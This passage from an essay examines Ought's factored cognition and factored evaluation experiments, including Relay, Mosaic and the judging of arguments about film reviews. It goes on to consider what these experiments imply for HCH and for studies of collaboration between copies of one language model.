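Differences in skill can also spoil a handoff, even when both people are doing their best. A strong mathematician might write "derive a formula for the number of arrangements" as the next task, expecting it to take ten minutes. If her successor has never derived such a formula, he makes no progress during his turn, and the note he leaves may make a sound approach look unworkable.

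The players also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. Someone solving a puzzle alone tries to get as far as possible, but according to Ought, a chain does better if each player makes a small contribution and leaves the next one in a better position, and people tended to need several attempts to learn this. The average volunteer made fewer than three attempts, and since a smaller group did much of the work, most volunteers probably stopped before they had learned it. A chain could easily include some players who were trying to help their successors and others who were trying to solve the puzzle themselves.

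Ought listed three practices that seemed helpful:

- Players can use part of a turn to plan the next one, by restating the problem in simpler terms and organising what the next player will see.
- They can write tests that check whether the solution to a subproblem is correct.
- They can keep a list of tasks that distinguishes good next steps from tasks that are still too vague.

All three strategies take more time than one person working alone would need. Ought considered them reasonable but did not think it had learned anything substantial about which were most promising. By the end of the year, it had begun to run Relay with teams instead of a large pool of strangers.

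### Mosaic: reading questions in a tree

Mosaic came closer to the decomposition trees described in the theory. Each question had its own workspace, a page where a worker could ask subquestions and write an answer. Workers saw one workspace at a time. Longer text could go behind pointers, links that workers opened only if they needed the contents.

In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants from organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Every session except the last had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

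In the second session, which is typical, the group worked on five questions and produced five trees. Participants were isolated from each other's workspaces, but during the session they also met in a chat to discuss strategy, including how to ask and answer questions, and whatever had gone wrong. Relay players had a strategy chat too, but they came from a larger pool, and fewer of them took part repeatedly.

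Ought had expected a human manager to hand out the work. The manager found this harder than anticipated, so the developer Zak Miller added an automatic scheduler to the software. It kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly over the root questions, and made sure that workers resolved subquestions before the questions above them. These rules kept everyone busy, but none of them assigned related questions to the same person. A participant who had worked out what one question meant might work on a different passage next, while someone new to the first passage took up the question that depended on her answer.

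Each workspace also had a time budget, which a worker used up as she worked and could share with the subquestions she created. Suppose a question arrives with six minutes. A worker who spends 90 seconds on it can use the rest by giving 90 seconds to each of three subquestions. Whoever receives one of those subquestions has barely enough time to read and answer it, let alone split it further. The first worker has therefore decided how deep the tree can go, perhaps without knowing how hard the subquestion would be for someone who hasn't seen the passage.

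The 90-second limit forced people to break the work into small pieces, but it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected that the haste made the problems harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limiting the amount of text that could enter or leave a workspace, for instance to 400 characters, or roughly 70 words. With such a limit, a worker can think for as long as she likes without seeing the whole passage. The change probably prevents some misunderstandings, because people who are not in a hurry are less likely to misread a question. But it probably also causes others, because a worker limited to 70 words may leave out how she understood the question, which the reader needs to know to notice a mismatch.

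### The cost of splitting, and the use of oracles

A reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic. Groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted in their one-hour sessions, although Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

A tree could take two hours and still be fully consistent. Some of the extra time goes to writing down what a single reader would keep in her head. But the delay did limit what anyone could learn about consistency, because an unfinished tree has no root answer to check, and two contradictory answers may never reach the same person if the branches above them remain incomplete.

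To address the delay, Ought brought in participants it called oracles, who had unlimited time and full background information. The oracles directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether decomposition could work, and left the rest to the other participants. For example, an oracle might give a character's age if it was already clear that a group could find it in the passage by splitting up the search.

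An oracle's answer can replace a whole branch of the tree, along with every handoff in it. If a question would have had three subquestions, each with three of its own, one oracle removes twelve handoffs. The oracle has also read the whole passage, so she can tell what a badly worded question means. Using an oracle saves time, but a tree that succeeds with her help is weaker evidence that isolated workers would have understood each other.

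### No settled rules for working together

Most of what Ought learned from Mosaic concerned the software and the strategies, but Ought also found that shared norms, meaning rules that all the participants follow, mattered a lot when different people filled a tree. Ought gave the example of a worker with time left in her budget, who might use all of it in the hope of improving her answer, or return it if she sees no good use for it.

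Either rule can work if everyone follows it. If workers return time only when more wouldn't help, an asker who gets four minutes back knows that she has the best answer available. If they always use all their time, she knows that someone has at least tried. But if each worker follows her own rule, a colleague might return four minutes because she found the question easy, because she found it incomprehensible, or because she wanted to leave time for other branches. The asker has to guess whether to accept the answer, reword the question or give the time to someone else. Two branches may then receive very different amounts of effort for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

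In early internal trials, Ought asked participants to follow restrictions such as not using all the available time and not opening too many pointers. It then dropped these restrictions to make taking part simpler, and let people do whatever the software allowed to solve the question. This also gave them more room to follow different habits.

The participants proposed their own norms in a strategies document that they built up over several sessions, but by the end of December they still did not consistently endorse or follow these norms. The group was in many ways well placed to work consistently. Stuhlmüller described Ought's early participants as people who knew the research background, including what amplification was and what problem it was meant to solve. They also had the chat and the weekly sessions to agree on rules. Knowing the purpose of the work was evidently not enough to make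 them work in the same way.

However, the participants had only seven hours together, including time spent on discussion, and Ought kept changing the setup. A rule about 90-second budgets, for example, is of little use once a character limit has replaced the time limit. The lack of settled norms may reflect the project's short length and changing setup more than any lasting disagreement between the participants.

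Ought concluded that it wanted to keep mostly the same participants so they could become skilled at splitting questions and improve their strategies together. Its trouble with strangers in Relay had also suggested this. These participants are still different people, but they learn how their colleagues work and what they mean, which copies of one person would know from the start.

Ought was hesitant to draw conclusions about factored cognition itself, and said only that it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But the progress so far had taken repeated work on this one kind of problem, and Ought thought the experiments had probably not yet reached the hardest part. More ambitious tasks would also need far more workers. Ought's *What we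 do and why* (2019) reports that splitting up any task of interesting complexity in this way required extremely large trees, which was one reason the group turned to splitting up the evaluation of answers instead in March 2019.

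## Splitting the evaluation of arguments among judges: Ought's experiments of 2019 and 2020

From March 2019, Ought's participants split up the work of judging answers that other people had written, instead of building answers out of subquestions. Ought calls this factored evaluation. If the task is to list the nouns in a sentence, a participant in factored generation has to produce the list, whereas one in factored evaluation might only have to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

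### Why Ought changed course

Ought moved to factored evaluation partly because the trees of 2018 were extremely large. Oracles could answer whole branches, but someone still had to decide which branches the other participants should work through. Ought considered leaving that decision to adversaries, who would win by finding a case where splitting the work fails, and noted that this was already close to factored evaluation.

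Experts can also answer many questions well, so there is little point in having a crowd reproduce their answers piece by piece. The same goes for AI models, provided that people can tell whether a model's answer is good. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku puzzle takes much less time than solving it.

The remaining reason concerned training. Factored generation gives a model examples of good answers to copy. A model that can't copy them exactly will make mistakes, and the examples don't show which mistakes are worse. Judges who compare two answers do show which is worse, so a developer can use their choices as a reward.

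The change also meant that workers passed each other choices between two answers, which are harder to misread than free replies such as the ambiguous "$40 million" for the northern line. But a judge who reports only her choice doesn't reveal what she meant by "better", so two judges can still apply different standards without anyone noticing.

### One honest expert and one malicious one

Ought set up the new experiments as a game. A judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. She could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, so she never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each gave her an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick her into accepting a plausible but wrong answer.

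The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new round, in which the experts gave competing answers and a different judge had to pick the honest one. That judge could ask questions too, and this continued until judges chose without asking anything. The experts could lie about everything except the quotes from the review and where they appeared in it.

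Suppose the judge asks whether the reviewer likes the singer's voice. Both experts quote the word "fragile", but the honest one presents it as a complaint and the malicious one as praise. A second judge, who may know nothing else about the review, has to decide which expert is right. If she would use "fragile" as a compliment, she may pick the wrong answer, and the first judge will rely on it.

Misunderstandings in Relay and Mosaic were accidental, but in these experiments one participant had an interest in causing them. If judges handle 95% of questions correctly, a malicious expert who can steer the discussion towards the other 5% will win far more than 5% of the time. Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter that Ought also gave the malicious expert advantages the honest expert lacked, because human players may not think of the best tricks. If judges still chose correctly, that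 would be strong evidence that the setup rewards honest answers.

### What the game taught Ought

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week, compared with about 100 hours for all of Relay and Mosaic. Ought still had not shown that the judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge once people knew the rules, received feedback and tried to win. The players developed some interesting norms and tactics, but many of these were specific to the rules of the game or to Pitchfork reviews. Ought wanted methods that would also work on other open-ended questions. It concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic would have to work on strategies full time.

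Participants, staff and collaborators had proposed several strategies by then:

- Erol Can Akbaba's method splits each answer into separate claims and asks the experts for evidence on each.
- Liam Donovan's asks the experts for the probability that each answer is better, and for the parts of each that are likely to mislead.
- Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested asking the experts which procedure the judge should use to compare the answers, and then following it.
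- Saunders and Mati Roy proposed that the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, which judges would then check.

Each strategy would also give the judges a common way of working, but none removes the need for judgment. For example, if the experts recommend different procedures, two judges might still choose different ones. Ought considered none of the strategies sufficient on its own. Shah thought the difficulty of finding good strategies made it especially important to train the people who oversee AI systems, but he considered the experiments too exploratory to support big conclusions.

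Even skilled judges sometimes misread a question or a text and let the malicious expert win. Ought therefore decided it needed ensembling, which means giving several people the same subtask and choosing the answer by vote. This protects against one person's mistake but multiplies the work in trees that were already too large.

In one extreme case, a tree was still unfinished after more than two months. It had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and 22 participants had worked on it. A tree can reach 42 subquestions in only two levels if the first judge asks all six questions and the six judges below her do the same (6 + 36 = 42). Without an answer at the root, nobody could tell whether the judges' work had led to the right choice.

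Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agreed on one path to explore and accepted each other's answers in the rest of the tree. If every judge asked six questions, a full tree with three levels would contain 258 subquestions, while a single path would contain three. The shortcut removes most of the handoffs, but answers on unexplored branches can contradict each other without any judge noticing.

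Ought then planned to have its own staff devise strategies and to test how well participants carried them out, starting with single-layer trees.

### Arguments about film reviews

William Saunders and five colleagues ran the next study, which Ought published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. They dropped the live questioning and had experts write complete arguments in advance, much as Saunders and Roy had proposed. Judges then assessed the arguments one step at a time.

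For each argument, an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." She had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. Either way, she made the best case she could for the claim, using quotes and smaller claims. A different expert added rebuttals, which could only be quotes from the review.

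The result was a claim tree, which came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim, called the root claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim, and quotes supported each subclaim. Some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals.

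Each judge gave a probability from 0% to 100%. A judge who saw the root claim with its subclaims had to estimate how likely the root claim was, assuming the subclaims were true. A judge who saw a subclaim had to estimate how likely it was, given the quotes. No judge saw the whole review or the other steps, although some judged several steps of the same tree over time. In debate, a related proposal that Irving and colleagues published in 2018, a judge usually sees the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

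Ought built 51 trees about 51 reviews, and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The judges made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps, or 4.2 per tree, and each step received an average of 7.5 judgments.

This design leaves much less room for inconsistency than Mosaic does. Judges did not split questions or write them for each other, and everyone who judged a step saw the same text. They could still interpret that text differently or require different amounts of evidence.

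### From probabilities to a verdict

Ought combined several people's probabilities into one verdict on a step by taking a chosen percentile of them and calling the step valid if that value was above a chosen threshold.

Suppose four judges rate a step at 30%, 55%, 70% and 90%. There are three gaps between the four ratings, and a quarter of three is 0.75, so the 25th percentile is three-quarters of the way from the first rating to the second, or 30 + 0.75 × 25 = 48.75%. With a threshold of 50%, the step fails. The table shows the results for the same four ratings under three combinations of percentile and threshold that Ought tried.

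| Percentile | Combined probability | Threshold | Is the step valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.75% | 29% | yes |
| 25th | 48.75% | 50% | no |
| 50th | 62.5% | 75% | no |

Ought combined the judgments of individual steps into a verdict on the whole tree with a "weakest-link" rule, under which the root claim counts as true only if every step is valid. If three steps of an argument score 90% and the fourth scores 48.75%, the tree fails at a threshold of 50%. This is a form of the distributed premise-based procedure that List describes, because different people judge different premises and nobody votes on the conclusion.

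The rule rejects an argument if any single step fails. If each step of a sound four-step argument independently has an 80% chance of passing, the whole argument passes only 41% of the time, and the failure may be in a subclaim that the conclusion doesn't need. The rule can also accept an argument that is slightly doubtful at every step. Four steps that each score 60% all pass a threshold of 50%, but if they are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the chance that they all hold is only 13%.

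### Better than guessing, with the right settings

Ought measured precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall, the share of true claims that the judges accepted. It cared most about not accepting false claims. After seeing the data, it looked for the percentile and threshold at each depth that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
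|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The column for depth 0 shows how much the fitting can inflate a result. These judges saw no evidence, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. Suitable settings still produced perfect precision, because the rule accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

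The figures for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought wrote that it had restricted its analysis to 49. The two extra trees make little difference, since removing them would put the accuracy at depth 1 between 0.63 and 0.67 with the same settings. But the comparison between depths 1 and 2 was already weak, as the judges were right about 33 trees at depth 1 and 34 at depth 2, and Ought did not claim that the two depths differed significantly.

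The improvement over depth 0 is more convincing because it appeared across a range of settings. At depth 2, Ought also checked which trees contained a step whose 25th-percentile judgment was below 25%. Nine trees for false claims contained such a step, compared with one for a true claim. Judges who saw only a single step could therefore sometimes find the flaw in a bad argument.

Other settings gave much weaker results at depth 2:

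| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The last setting is worse than the first on all three measures, so the variation is not just the usual trade-off in which a stricter rule accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. The small sample also contributes to the instability, since the difference between 0.67 and 0.55 is only six trees.

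Under the successful settings, one judge also had most of the power. With seven or eight judgments on a step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, and one very low judgment could be enough to reject the root claim. The verdict therefore depends on the number of judgments per step, which Ought did not hold constant. For example, if each judge has a 5% chance of giving a sound step a stray low rating, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with four judges and 46% with twelve.

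### The same step, different probabilities

Ought found that judges evaluating the same step disagreed widely, whereas it had expected occasional errors that ensembling would smooth out. Some true claims received high probabilities from nearly every judge, but judges never agreed as widely that a false claim was false.

The judges shared a tendency to believe what they read. Their average probability was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert who wrote the claim considered it false. The experts were also more confident than the judges that their false claims were false. A higher threshold or a lower percentile can correct for this shared tendency, but not for disagreement in the same way, because if one judge says 20% and another says 80%, the setting determines whose view counts.

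Ought released the trees, all the judgments and each judge's written explanation. Ought does not say in its description of the dataset whether the entries identify the judges. If they do, anyone could check whether the same few judges gave most of the low ratings or whether different judges did so at different steps. Adjusting for each judge's habits would make sense in the first case but would achieve little in the second.

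### "Kids", "brats" and other ambiguous evidence

Ought also examined individual mistakes, calling a step valid if its 25th-percentile judgment exceeded 50%. By its count, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. (The precision and accuracy it reported for this setting imply eight false acceptances, not nine.)

One false claim, in simplified form, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Ebert used "kids" and "brats" to describe immature adults, one of whom had finished college. A judge who saw only the quotes could reasonably think the activists were teenagers.

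Ought described such cases with probabilities. A short quote q makes the claim S look likely, with P(S | q) above 0.6, but the whole review t makes it very unlikely, with P(S | q, t) below 0.1. The rebutting expert knew this, but the rules did not let her simply write "these people are adults". She could reply only with quotes of up to 200 characters, and the evidence was often spread over a review of about 5,000 characters.

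Ought traced three of the nine false acceptances partly to ambiguous or figurative evidence. For the 12 rejections of true claims, it listed three related causes, which could apply to the same tree:

- In six trees, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect.
- In five, it was unclear whether the root claim was true.
- In three, the tree contained an ambiguous or poorly defined claim.

Together these causes affected eight of the 12 trees, although some of those eight may have had indirect evidence and no ambiguity. In one review, the critic describes a decent woman named Ruth who suffers a string of small humiliations, including having a stranger spoil the plot of her book. The whole paragraph suggests that the film is good, but no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality.

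The five unclear root claims cast doubt on the accuracy figures, because the study counted a claim as true or false according to the expert who wrote it. If a second careful reader of the whole review might have disagreed with her, a judge's "error" could just be a different reading. Ought proposed having several people check each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it.

In eight of the nine cases where judges accepted a false claim, they overlooked that evidence was missing, and in eight, individual steps were too complex. Both problems were more common than ambiguity. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film made political statements and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Each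 subclaim seemed relevant, and the judges missed the gap between them and the conclusion. The rebutting expert couldn't point out the gap because no quote from the review stated it.

### How Ought read its results

Ought took the disagreement as a sign that the task was not clear enough to participants, and suggested clearer guidelines or an even simpler task, such as judging arguments about arithmetic. This is plausible, because a probability can be hard to interpret when a judge is told to assume the subclaims are true but doubts one of them. However, clearer instructions would not have supplied missing facts, such as the activists' ages. Ought had not tried these remedies and did not claim they would work.

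It listed several other reasons for caution:

- The same expert chose the claim and built the argument for it, with instructions to pick claims that suited depth-2 trees. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study.
- The claims required only small inferences from the text, so the results may not extend to harder ones.
- Experts might be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones, which would make false claims easier to spot for reasons unrelated to the method.
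- Judges of a root claim at depth 2 could see up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1.
- The instructions to judges changed slightly during the study, though Ought doubted that this mattered much.
- Some judges had already seen other steps of the same tree, which Ought called "information contamination".

The limit on what depth 2 adds matters especially for factored evaluation, because there would be no reason to split the argument further if people could judge the claims just as well from a few quotes. Ought wanted to show that accuracy improves as trees get deeper, and hoped that depth-5 trees could eventually support judgments about whole collections of books. It considered comparing depth 1 with greater depths one of the most interesting ways to continue.

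### The end of the human experiments

Ought never published that comparison. Evans (2020) shared the study on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, presenting it as a report on recent experiments. Some years later, probably in 2023, Wei Dai commented that the results did not seem very conclusive. He asked whether this was the final update, what had happened, and what it implied for alignment methods based on factored cognition. Nobody replied under the post.

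The study was the final update on these experiments. Ought later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had wrapped up factored evaluation at the end of 2019, and its list of announcements, *Updates*, includes no further experiments of this kind. It probably did not stop for lack of money, since Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in donations a month after publishing the study.

Ought turned to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. In October, Ought (2020) still counted factored cognition and factored evaluation among "yet unproven approaches" and described forecasting as a way to test delegating thought to AI. By December, it was looking for people to test a research assistant based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, as part of the work on Elicit (jungofthewon, 2020, *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*).

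In August 2022, while answering questions online, Ought explained more fully why it had moved to building a product. Choosing a suitable task for the human experiments had seemed about as hard as choosing the method to test. When an experiment failed, the staff could not easily tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. A product at least gave the staff real tasks to try their ideas on.

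Ought continued to work on factored cognition through Elicit, which it described as an implementation of the idea. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, Elicit might split the question into whether the participants and the researchers were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Language models answer these subquestions, so the process no longer depends on having a different person answer each one. Ought also released software for building such chains of model calls, and later turned Elicit into an independent company with $9 million in venture funding.

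## Different people or missing context: separating the causes

Ought's groups differed from one person working alone in who did the work, how much context they had and how much time they had. In Relay, a new person took over every ten minutes, knowing only what the previous people had written down. Any of these differences could have caused a chain to fail, and Ben Goldhaber, who ran the games, could not tell what had caused the low success rate.

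Comparing Relay with Mosaic doesn't show whether inconsistency comes from using different people or from missing context. Mosaic's participants knew each other's habits better than Relay's strangers did, but their tasks, time limits and access to context were different too.

One Relay player later said that the game felt a lot like collaborating with oneself across time. Someone who returns to a project without good notes has to spend time working out what she did before. Goldhaber made a similar comparison, describing a project he leaves for a week as a relay between past, present and future Ben. If they are right, much of the difficulty in Relay came from the interruptions, and copies of one person would face it too. But someone who returns to her own project still has the same skills and can usually read her own shorthand. One reader of the Relay write-up asked how work divided between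 different people compares with work divided between "versions of you" at different times. Relay had no chains in which one person took every turn, so its results can't be used to make this comparison.

### Different judges as a way to withhold context

The 2020 study of film reviews held more things constant, since everyone who judged a step read the same text. But it used many judges to keep context out, not to test how people differ. Ought worried about what it called information contamination, in which a judge rates a step differently because she knows other things about the tree.

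Judges who had seen one step of a tree could still rate others, and many did because the pool was small. Ought avoided this when it could and never showed anyone both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. It also asked judges whether they were contaminated and excluded the ratings of those who said yes. Some contaminated ratings probably remained, because it is hard for judges to know how they would have rated a step if they had known less.

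Ought's suggested remedy for context leaking between steps was a larger pool of participants. Fewer judges would then see several steps of one tree, but each tree would also involve more people, so neighbouring steps would be more likely to reflect different judges' habits.

The study varied the evidence judges saw. At depth 0, where they saw no quotes, the median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. Judges were more accurate with quotes, so some context clearly helped. But Ought did not report whether quotes also brought judges' ratings closer together. Only the experts read whole reviews, and they had also chosen the claims, so missing context was just one of several possible reasons for a judge to disagree with an expert.

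### What a spread of ratings contains

A simple model helps to show what the judges' disagreement could consist of. When a judge rates a step, her rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = true value of the step + her general leaning + her particular reaction to that step + occasional noise

The true value is the probability that an ideal reader would give. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, describe three sources of error in judges' ratings. Level noise comes from a judge's general leaning, such as a tendency to rate everything generously. Pattern noise comes from a judge's reaction to particular material. For example, a judge who loves war films might read a quote about a battle as praise, though she has no such tendency on other subjects. Occasion noise is whatever would make the same judge rate the same step differently tomorrow.

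Suppose their standard deviations, which measure the typical size of each error, are 10, 15 and 10 percentage points. These figures are only an illustration. If the errors are independent and average out to zero over all possible judges, their squares add:

| Who rates the step | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | √(10² + 15² + 10²) | 20.6 points |
| Average of five different judges | √((10² + 15² + 10²) / 5) | 9.2 points |
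| Average of five copies of one randomly chosen judge | √(10² + 15² + 10² / 5) | 18.6 points |

Copies of a judge share the same leaning and react to a step in the same way, so these errors no longer cause disagreement, but the errors remain in the average. Two copies typically differ by 14.1 points, and two different judges by 29.2. The copies therefore look about twice as consistent, even though their average is about twice as far from the truth.

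Different judges have this advantage only when several of them rate the same step. If each step gets a single rating, the typical error is 20.6 points whether copies or different judges do the rating, and any difference between them depends on how the errors combine further up the tree. If the root worker compares two steps rated by copies, their shared leaning cancels out, and the typical error in the comparison is 25.5 points, compared with 29.2 for two different judges. But if she adds up four steps, the copies' shared leaning is counted four times, and the typical error is 53.9 points, compared with 41.2 for four different judges. So copies are better for comparing two transit designs on the same scale, and different people are better for adding up many estimates.

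Missing context can have two effects in this model. It can mislead everyone in the same direction, as when the words "kids" and "brats" made adult activists sound like teenagers. Using more judges, or copies of one judge, won't correct this. Missing context can also make judges disagree, because they fill the gap with different guesses. One judge pictures high-school students and another spoiled adults, and both would give up their guess after reading that one of the activists had finished college.

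Wide disagreement among people who read the same text is weak evidence that the people themselves are the problem, since they may disagree only because the text leaves something out. In that case, either the full review or a tree of copies would remove the disagreement, but only the full review would reliably correct the mistake.

Ought's published analysis doesn't show how much of the variation in ratings came from judges' general leanings, their stable reactions to particular steps, or their passing moods. A judge's average over many steps might show her general leaning, but separating her stable reaction to a step from a passing mood requires her to rate that step more than once. Ought does not report that anyone did this.

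### From Ought's groups to HCH

Someone who takes Ought's difficulties as evidence against HCH needs an argument along these lines:

1. Groups of different people, each with little context, did not produce reliable answers.
2. They failed because each person had too little context.
3. Copies of one person in HCH would have just as little.
4. Nothing else about the copies would make up for it.

It would follow that HCH does not produce reliable answers either.

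Ought's results only partly support the claim that its groups were unreliable. Many of the 2018 groups ran out of time, and the 2020 judges did better than chance with some settings. Showing that missing context was the cause is even harder, because uneven skill, lack of practice or the absence of common rules could have made an attempt fail even when it had enough context.

Copies of one person would lack the same facts as Ought's participants, but they would know some things the participants didn't. A copy who receives a badly worded question can ask himself what he would have meant by it. The person could also have practised splitting questions for years before being copied, so every copy would benefit. HCH may also give each copy far more time, and use far larger trees, than Ought could.

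One participant in an online discussion of Ought's work accepted that factored cognition might succeed even if no small group of people ever solved the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. The participant thought Ought tended to choose experiments whose success would help make a case for safety, but whose failure wouldn't show that factored cognition can't work.

A small group's failure may be only weak evidence that copies would fail too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that copies would work. She expects a small group of different people to fail 80% of the time if copies would work and 95% of the time if they wouldn't. When the group fails, her confidence in copies should drop to about 46%. The drop would be larger if she had reason to think that a small group would usually succeed whenever copies would.

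Success with a mixed group would not automatically carry over to copies of one person either, because a mixed group knows more than any one member. If each person has a 30% chance of knowing a fact that the task requires, at least one of five people knows it 83% of the time. Five copies of one randomly chosen person either all know it or all don't, so their chance is 30%. The mixed group benefits only if the question reaches a member who knows the fact. If the tree sends the question to a single random worker, the chance is 30% in both cases.

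Different people can also catch each other's mistakes. A copy of the programmer who introduced a bug may overlook it for the same reason the original did, whereas a different programmer might notice it. If a mixed group gets the right answer because its members correct each other, copies of one member might get it wrong.

A coherent result from different people in Ought's kind of experiment is encouraging for HCH, because people who can understand each other's questions despite different vocabularies should find it no harder with a single vocabulary. An incoherent result is less informative, because copies of one person might have avoided the trouble.

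### Copies of one language model

Language models offer a partial control for differences between people. A developer can start many instances of the same model, all with the same abilities and tendencies, and each begins with only the text it receives. They therefore resemble copies of Hugh more closely than any group of volunteers does.

In the theoretical model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a fresh start has the same effect whether or not a new agent takes over. A single agent that clears its working text between the branches of a task counts as a divided system and incurs the same penalty per handoff. Something similar may hold for people, since the Relay player compared the experience to returning to one's own project.

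Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, ran a close experimental equivalent with 32 models. The task was to find a route through a maze of six by six cells. Each model tried it in three settings, with 100 runs in each:

- One agent saw the whole map.
- One agent saw two copies of the map, each with about half the cells hidden, which together contained everything.
- Two agents running on the same model saw one of these copies each and had to agree on every move.

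The score was the share of the distance to the goal that the route covered. With the whole map, half the models were nearly perfect. Giving one agent the map split into two copies significantly lowered the score for about a third of the models, and giving each of two identical agents one of the copies lowered it for virtually all of them. The single agent already had to combine the two copies, so the further drop came from having to combine them through conversation. The agents in a pair differed only in what they saw, not in knowledge or ability.

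In one conversation, two instances of Grok 3 misunderstood each other's coordinates. The first gave the row and then the column, without saying so, and the second read the column first. The mistake wasn't immediately visible because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems. This is the same kind of mismatch as the ambiguous "$40 million" in the transit example.

Copies of one person might therefore misunderstand each other more often than the theory suggests, since they know the same conventions but may choose different ones. For example, Hugh may be equally comfortable with either order of coordinates and use whichever comes to mind. A second Hugh would know both orders, but not which one the first had used.

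Davidson and colleagues also paired different models. After adjusting for factors such as the models' strength, they found that the odds of any disagreement were 0.60 times as high for identical pairs as for mixed pairs. For example, if mixed pairs disagreed in half their runs, identical pairs would disagree in about 38%. When they did disagree, identical pairs were about as likely as mixed pairs to argue over strategy or the meaning of their messages rather than facts about the maze (odds ratio 0.97).

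A mismatch between models could also lower the score. Two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. When the strong model o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the score also depended on which model spoke first. The pair scored 0.77 when o3 did and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to imitate the vaguer style of its partner's opening message.

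### Perfect reasoners with half the facts each

The maze agents made reasoning mistakes, so missing context alone may not explain their failures. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a mathematical example in which two agents reason perfectly and still reach the wrong decision.

The agents, Alice and Bob, have to answer a yes-or-no question that depends on three coin flips. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. Write b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the flips, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails. With all three known, the probability that the answer is yes is

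0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the flips are heads, tails, heads. The probability of yes is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so the better answer is no. Alice speaks first, then Bob, then Alice again, and each may pass on only the answer that looks better:

1. Alice knows that the first flip was heads but can't predict how the other terms will turn out without Bob's flip. She puts the probability at 0.70 and says yes.
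2. Bob learns from her yes that the first flip was heads. He subtracts 0.15 for his tails, gets 0.55 and also says yes.
3. Alice knows that Bob would have said yes with heads or tails. She has learned nothing, so she repeats her yes.

If they pass on probabilities instead, Alice can infer from Bob's 0.55 that his flip was tails. She subtracts another 0.10 and correctly answers no. Over all possible flips, passing on only the preferred answer leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

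The loss comes entirely from context that the two agents' messages leave out. Neither agent has a personal leaning, reacts oddly to the evidence or misunderstands the other. Similarly, a judge in Ought's first evaluation game reported only which of two answers she preferred, not how close the choice was. But real language models don't avoid the problem just by stating probabilities. Shi and colleagues found that in the maze task, the models' raw estimates were often no more useful to a partner than a proposed move, because the estimates were biased.

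### Facts that nobody mentions

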